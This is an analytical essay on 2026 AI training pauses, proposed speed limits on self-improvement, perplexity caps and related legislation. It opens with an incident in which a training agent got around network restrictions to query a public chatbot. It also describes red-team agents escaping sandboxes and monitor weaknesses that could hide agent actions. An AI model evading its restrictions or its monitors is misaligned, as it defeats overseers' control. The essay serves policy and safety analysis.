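OpenAI's new safeguards failed about a month after it announced them. On 20 September, an agent in training was looking for information about a person, using only stored copies of web pages. When its searches failed, it found a way around the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported that the automatic shutdown did not work and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, rather than within the 30 minutes the August rule allowed.

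OpenAI ended that training run and then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with software tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. This pause was much broader than the one in August, which had left smaller runs going. On 28 September the company also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

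Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the day of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt to Friday 25 September, which would mean the wider pause lasted about six days.

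During that time, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, including one in a widely used compression tool, and ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. It said it had found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

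The work suited a short pause because it had a clear purpose and an end that engineers could test for, much like the containment rules that let biologists resume gene splicing in 1975. But it dealt with the barriers around the model, not the model's tendency to get past them. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reported that the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, and that OpenAI would not resume training that model. Six or eleven days was very little time to find out why a penalty was not enough, though better barriers give researchers more time to do so.

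OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described several weaknesses they found in the company's internal monitoring during a review earlier in the year, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore had to take OpenAI's word that it had met the condition for restarting.

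In November OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", again without giving a figure. It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. That is a fair complaint, though its competitors could make the same complaint about OpenAI.

### Anthropic, November 2026

In late November, Anthropic became the first of the two to postpone a major training run without an incident prompting it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but said companies had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported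 the company would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by then.

Scripps News also reported that Anthropic held back the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up, although it had released updated versions of its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. The report said Anthropic had also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

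The company is using the six weeks mostly for security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It was also improving the data and exercises it trains its models on and, before adopting new training methods, checking whether they would make models harder to monitor.

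Much of this is useful only if it happens before pretraining. A company cannot choose better data for a finished run, and someone can steal the weights once they exist. The delay is therefore better timed than OpenAI's pauses, which began after models had got out.

However, the delay stops only pretraining. At the rates assumed earlier to illustrate the overhang, with chips and methods each improving threefold a year, effective compute grows by about 29% in six weeks. Anthropic could start a somewhat more powerful run in January than it would have started in November. The increase is far too small to make the delay backfire, but it means the company gives up less than six weeks of progress.

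Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he described delays to the company's launches as costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding about $200 billion to its value, whereas the loss imagined in the essay about version 3 was $2 billion a day. Shares that had been trading for less than two weeks can move that much for other reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that a company can announce a short delay without its share price collapsing.

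### What 14 days would do

The waiting period is the only one of these measures aimed directly at self-improvement, and it slows progress more when new models follow each other quickly. If a company needs *T* days to produce a new generation and each generation must wait *w* days before it can help with the next, progress runs at *T* / (*T* + *w*) of its former speed. A 14-day wait would slow progress by 7% if each generation takes six months to produce, by 32% if it takes one month, and by 50% if it takes two weeks.

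A fixed wait therefore slows development only a little now, but more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when people most want to slow it. The formula overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. A company could also avoid the rule by improving one model continuously and never declaring a new one finished.

Two weeks may be enough to run tests and look for obvious misbehaviour, but it is probably not enough to find out why a model misbehaves. It is also much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested, or even the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

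### What one company can do alone

None of these pauses bound a competitor. Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff in September, but each company that later paused decided to do so on its own. That limits how long the pauses can last. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week pause uses up half the lead. A company could accept that to repair its security, but pausing for the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk would put it behind its rival.

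Both companies' conditions for ending their pauses are vague. OpenAI said it would resume when it was "confident" in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. That is sensible for one company acting in good faith, but a competitor deciding whether to wait too needs to know what counts as "enough" and who decides.

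Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, who could in principle confirm that pretraining has not begun. Zvi considers this an excellent commitment but says the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also objects to Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, because Amodei does not explain how the company would find out.

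That assurance is much less definite than the promise Anthropic was making in 2025. The old policy named an ability that testers could look for, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet they did so and delayed a launch. The new assurance depends on a change of mind among people whose company had just raised $81 billion to build the technology.

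## Proposed limits on speed, and the objections to them, autumn 2026

The companies that paused in 2026 could slow only their own work. On 30 November, Dario Amodei disclosed Anthropic's six-week delay and asked Congress for limits on every American developer. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Amodei's main new proposal is a compulsory wait before a new model may help build the next one. OpenAI proposes a measured level of ability that no developer may pass until people can monitor models better.

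### A compulsory wait

Under Amodei's proposal, a company that finished a frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People could study the model in the meantime.

The wait is one of five principles Amodei wants in a federal law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes three of the others. Companies would assess the risks before each training run and before using a model in-house. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* explains the last principle, which would stop companies from training or deploying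 more capable systems until they met the corresponding safety standards.

Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor is a little too generous. By absorbing neutrons, a control rod can reduce the number of new fissions in each generation until the reaction dies out, but a waiting period only puts more time between generations of models. Each new model could still improve on the last by as much as before.

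If a company needs *T* days to build a generation and then has to wait *w* days, it produces 365 / (*T* + *w*) generations a year. The building times below are assumptions, and the shorter one represents a company that has automated most of its research.

| Time to build a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
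| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 days | 18 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

A company that builds models six times as fast produces six times as many generations if there is no rule, but less than twice as many if it must wait 90 days for each one. Even if it could build a model instantly, the 90-day wait would limit it to four a year. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's trial would allow 26, so it is much too short to restrain a company that has automated its research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic may lengthen it.

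### Older models during the wait

These figures hold only if no research gets done during the wait, but a company could keep using its older models. Suppose the previous model does the same research at half the speed. If a generation takes 120 days, the previous model would do 45 days' worth of that work during a 90-day wait, and the new model could finish the rest in 75 days. Generations would then come every 165 days instead of every 210, or 2.2 a year.

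The faster research is, the more a company can weaken the rule by using older models. If the previous model works at half the speed of the newest, it could do a 20-day job in 40 days and finish the next generation before the newest model was allowed to start. The company could not keep up that pace, because it would then have to use even older, slower models. If each model is half as fast as its successor, new generations would eventually arrive about every 57 days, or 6.4 a year. That is almost twice as many as the table shows, but about a third of the 18 a year without a rule.

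Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts safety research, which leaves a second gap. Alignment work often makes models more useful as well, so a company could learn a lot about building the next model from research it honestly described as safety work.

California's government has recommended a limit that would cover older models too. As Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state could cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. Old models need chips too, so the cap would add a restraint beyond waiting for permission to use the newest models. But inspectors would have to decide which work counts as AI research, which is harder than checking when a company finished a model. The recommendation is not yet law and goes to a legislature that returns on 7 December.

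### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would limit the level that models reach instead of the time between models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests measuring that level by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The more probability it gives to the tokens that do come next, the lower its perplexity.

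Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the next three tokens in a text. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e*<sup>0.77</sup>, or about 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. The perplexities in this table follow from the log-perplexities it published, assuming natural logarithms:

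| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. One condition could be finding a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought, which is becoming less reliable. According to OpenAI, Altman and Brockman also want the first condition to concern how well people can monitor models.

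A limit on perplexity would fix a weakness of limits on computing power, which allow stronger and stronger models as training methods improve. The perplexity limit would stay the same however little computing power a developer needed to reach it. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, so they could stop at the limit instead of discovering afterwards that they had passed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of pacing, as Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

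Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He thinks many advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as early as 2027, so the industry may not have long to choose a limit.

### Four faults that Pachocki concedes

Developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 100-byte passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 20. If one model divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would give both models a score of 0.2, but the differences in test data would remain.

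Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, which could be compared with OpenAI's only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. A common limit would need test data that all developers could use and none could train on.

Pachocki also admits that perplexity does not measure any task people care about. He expects new abilities as perplexity falls but cannot say which ones. The results in mathematics came after a model reached 0.76, but Zvi asks how much of that improvement came from better prediction, since so much else was improving too. A government could therefore hardly say what danger a limit of 0.70 would prevent.

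The most serious fault is that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi notes that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company introduced reasoning models in that time. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have stopped very little of that progress. Scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes the measure more useful now. But if a limit blocked pretraining, developers could go back to relying on later training.

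Finally, some text is impossible to predict, so there is a floor below which a model's score cannot fall, and nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 64% if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits could allow increasingly large leaps.

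These faults are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and Pachocki proposes using it with other measurements. Publishing the scores is useful even without a limit, because outsiders can then see whether a company's models are improving faster. Zvi urged Anthropic to publish its scores, but acknowledged that securities law might make this difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its sale of shares ends.

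### The SAFE AI Act

A draft bill in Congress would let a government agency set limits of either kind. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

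The draft bill is the first to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

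The power to limit inputs looks easier to use than the power to limit growth in capability. An agency could count chips, or the days since a company finished a model. To limit growth, it would need an agreed measure of capability, and even METR's data on Anthropic supported very different estimates of the speed-up. A company accused of improving its models too fast could pick the analysis that suited it.

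The bill also has a timing problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in early 2027, CAISI could not set a speed limit until the middle of 2028. Wiblin thinks any measure to slow self-improvement must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. If he is right, only the emergency power would be available in time, and it is better suited to halting a particular dangerous model than to limiting the general pace of development.

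### Rivals who carry on

Anthropic delayed its training run in the same autumn that Google released four Gemini 4 models, between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The leading American developers were only a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days after every model could soon fall behind.

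That is a good objection to a voluntary wait, but a law would bind Google too. Companies need such a law partly because they watch one another's standards. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. One careless company could therefore lead a more careful one to weaken its safeguards.

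An American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If each generation took 120 days and the law added a 90-day wait, American developers would move at 57% of their former speed. Chinese developers moving at the old American speed would then close a six-month gap in 14 months and a 12-month gap in 28. If each generation took 20 days, American developers would move at 18% of their former speed, and the gaps would close in 7 and 15 months.

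These figures are pessimistic because they assume that Chinese developers would advance as fast with nobody ahead of them to copy. The shorter times also assume that they had automated their own research equally well. Amodei also wants to slow them by tightening export controls on AI chips and related technology, and supports three bills to do so that lawmakers are trying to add to this year's defence legislation. Zvi thinks the United States' lead is even larger than Amodei believes.

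The United States could therefore probably keep a compulsory wait in place for about a year without losing its lead. The case for keeping it much longer is weaker unless China adopts something similar.

### Washington and Beijing

In September, President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

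Later that month Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of the leading companies, including Amodei, Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external audits, though it left room for later regulation. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. None of this limits speed, but if Congress passed a limit, auditors already working inside the companies could check whether they complied.

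Democrats will control Congress from January, which makes a law more likely. Trump could still veto it, and Wiblin doubts that Congress yet has the votes to override him.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the US and Chinese governments have both so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The most concrete cooperation is the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. That falls well short of even the gradual route suggested with the 2025 treaty.

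### Companies that write their own rules

Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, as saying of Amodei's plan, "It's Skynet with a press office." Le Pogam thinks the plan would let the leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off.

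Anthropic's lobbying has given critics some evidence. In October it was privately promoting its own bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would need a judge's order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Companies could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws.

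Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in the House. Six weeks later Amodei asked for more, and he now wants federal rules to mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says that complying with those rules should not protect companies from lawsuits.

The waiting period would be a strange way for leading companies to protect themselves, because it applies only to frontier models and would hold back Anthropic while a smaller company caught up. Trump's complaint that the leaders are asking for their own ruin is hard to reconcile with Le Pogam's complaint that they are asking for protection. Audits and embedded evaluators are more likely to favour big companies, because a newcomer would have to pay for them out of a smaller budget. The original FRONTIER Act dealt with this by adjusting its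 requirements to a company's revenue and resources.

Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can extend a wait indefinitely has great power over a company, and an official could use that power to punish a political opponent. Requiring a judge's approval would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency. A wait of fixed length, set by law, would leave officials less to decide.

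Antitrust law is a separate problem, and it affects OpenAI's plan more than Amodei's. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to build better models could look like an agreement to restrict output. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, although the society said the ban protected public safety.

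A company that waits on its own, as Anthropic is doing, avoids this antitrust problem because it has made no agreement with a competitor. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law. If they want to agree on a perplexity limit among themselves, they would be safer with an explicit exemption from Congress, since an accord with the president is probably not enough. The antitrust risk is therefore a reason to put limits in legislation rather than do without them.

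### Whether a ban needs mass surveillance

At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on the biggest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports the exchange.

Hodak exaggerates if the pause covers only the biggest training runs, because inspectors would have to watch large data centres, not private homes. But as training methods improve, smaller clusters will be able to train equally capable models, so his objection is weak against a one-year pause and much stronger against one lasting several decades.

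In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These can run a finished model but lack some of the operations needed to train one. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that this would allow a pause of about ten years while people kept using existing models. The chips could also be built to run only approved models.

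The restriction would be in the hardware, so nobody would have to monitor what the owners of new chips did with them. The plan does less about the training chips companies already have, which governments would still need to find and monitor, or wait for them to wear out. Someone would also have the power to decide which models the new chips could run, which might trouble Hodak as much as inspections would.

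To enforce a compulsory wait, inspectors would have to see which model had done which research, rather than search for hidden chips at known companies. Embedded evaluators could check this if they had the full access they were promised. Until they have it, the wait would depend partly on the companies' honesty.

### Ordinary research with AI

Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has a different objection to limits on self-improvement. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he agrees that letting AI control the development of its successors would be a bad idea, and he supports laws to prevent it. But he distinguishes this from using AI as an ingredient in making more AI, which people have long done. He fears that alarm about giving AI control will lead to policies against using it as an ingredient, which would harm medicine, economic growth and national security.

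This objection applies to Amodei's wait. For up to 90 days, researchers could not use a new model to improve future ones, even if they checked every line it wrote. A rule requiring human oversight, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, would target the danger more precisely, but it would be easier to evade, because a company could have an engineer approve thousands of changes that nobody understood. With the wait, an inspector can tell whether a company has complied.

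In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a position between Ball's and Amodei's. They want the government to prepare for a slowdown through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved smaller than people fear, and they leave open whether it will ever need to use them. That is sensible if the government has time to decide later, but people who want a full stop deny that it does.

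### Calls for a full stop

Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause. He told the DealBook audience that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, and "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". His pause would cover the biggest training runs but exempt specialised models, such as those for voices or predicting protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more secure and helping repair critical infrastructure.

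His explanation is a partial answer to the objection that he is asking too late. Narrow rules take time to design and test, so fewer of them remain practical as the dangerous step approaches, and a late request may have to be more drastic than an early one. But he named no condition for ending the pause, at least according to Constantin's report, and without one it could become the permanent ban that Matthew Barnett warned about in 2023.

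Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, also called for a pause in November. He wants it to last until alignment and security are in a much better state, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Someone who believes this has little reason to support a law that takes effect in 18 months.

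Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently. They define it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the government. Casar repeated the demand after Amodei's essay, writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also reports that AI safety experts thought Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

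Representative Ro Khanna's proposal targets the next step more directly. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, it has an end condition, although the ban's length would depend on how soon the government wrote the safeguards. The proposal would also need to distinguish self-improvement from the ordinary research that Ball wants to protect.

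Arithmetic supports the critics who say pacing does too little. A compulsory wait adds the same number of days to each generation, however fast the company works. A 90-day wait would postpone a model that can build its successor alone by 360 days if that model is four generations away, but by only 90 days if it is one generation away. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, and the wait would provide that only if the model is at least four generations away. An agency could extend the wait, but it would first have to recognise how close the model was.

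The rest of Amodei's plan might allow more time, since his fifth principle would stop a company that failed to meet safety standards. Zvi supports the principles but doubts that risk reports and tests will have much effect. A company could write a report that satisfied the law without revealing much. Zvi notes that Anthropic already produces one document for a California law and keeps a separate policy. Strict standards enforced by an independent agency could turn pacing into a pause whenever safety work fell behind, but if companies could meet the standards easily, only the wait would slow them down.

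### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

Amodei wants the government to be able to temporarily halt the development of a particular model if it is too powerful to contain. He opposes stopping the whole field because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely.

The last reason rests on Amodei's long-held view that a model's danger depends on how developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He also says careful companies can persuade others to copy them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the person to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest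 in the practice.

He admits that this strategy works better for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. A pause would take away the means by which Anthropic hopes to influence others, so he understandably prefers to slow down. But the argument shows only that developers can change the size of the risk, not that they can make it small enough in the time they have. His request for more time suggests that he isn't sure they can.

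Amodei's first reason against a pause, that China would get ahead, applies only if the United States pauses alone. If China stopped too and both could verify it, neither would get ahead. His second reason, that a pause would delay the benefits of AI, is a reason to keep a pause short, because most of the benefits would still come later, though people who died in the meantime would miss them. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone able to build frontier AI.

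In June, Anthropic offered to pause if its rivals verifiably did too. In November, though, Amodei called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Better verification and an agreement with China could change his mind if he objects only because others would carry on, but not if he would object even to a pause that everyone kept.
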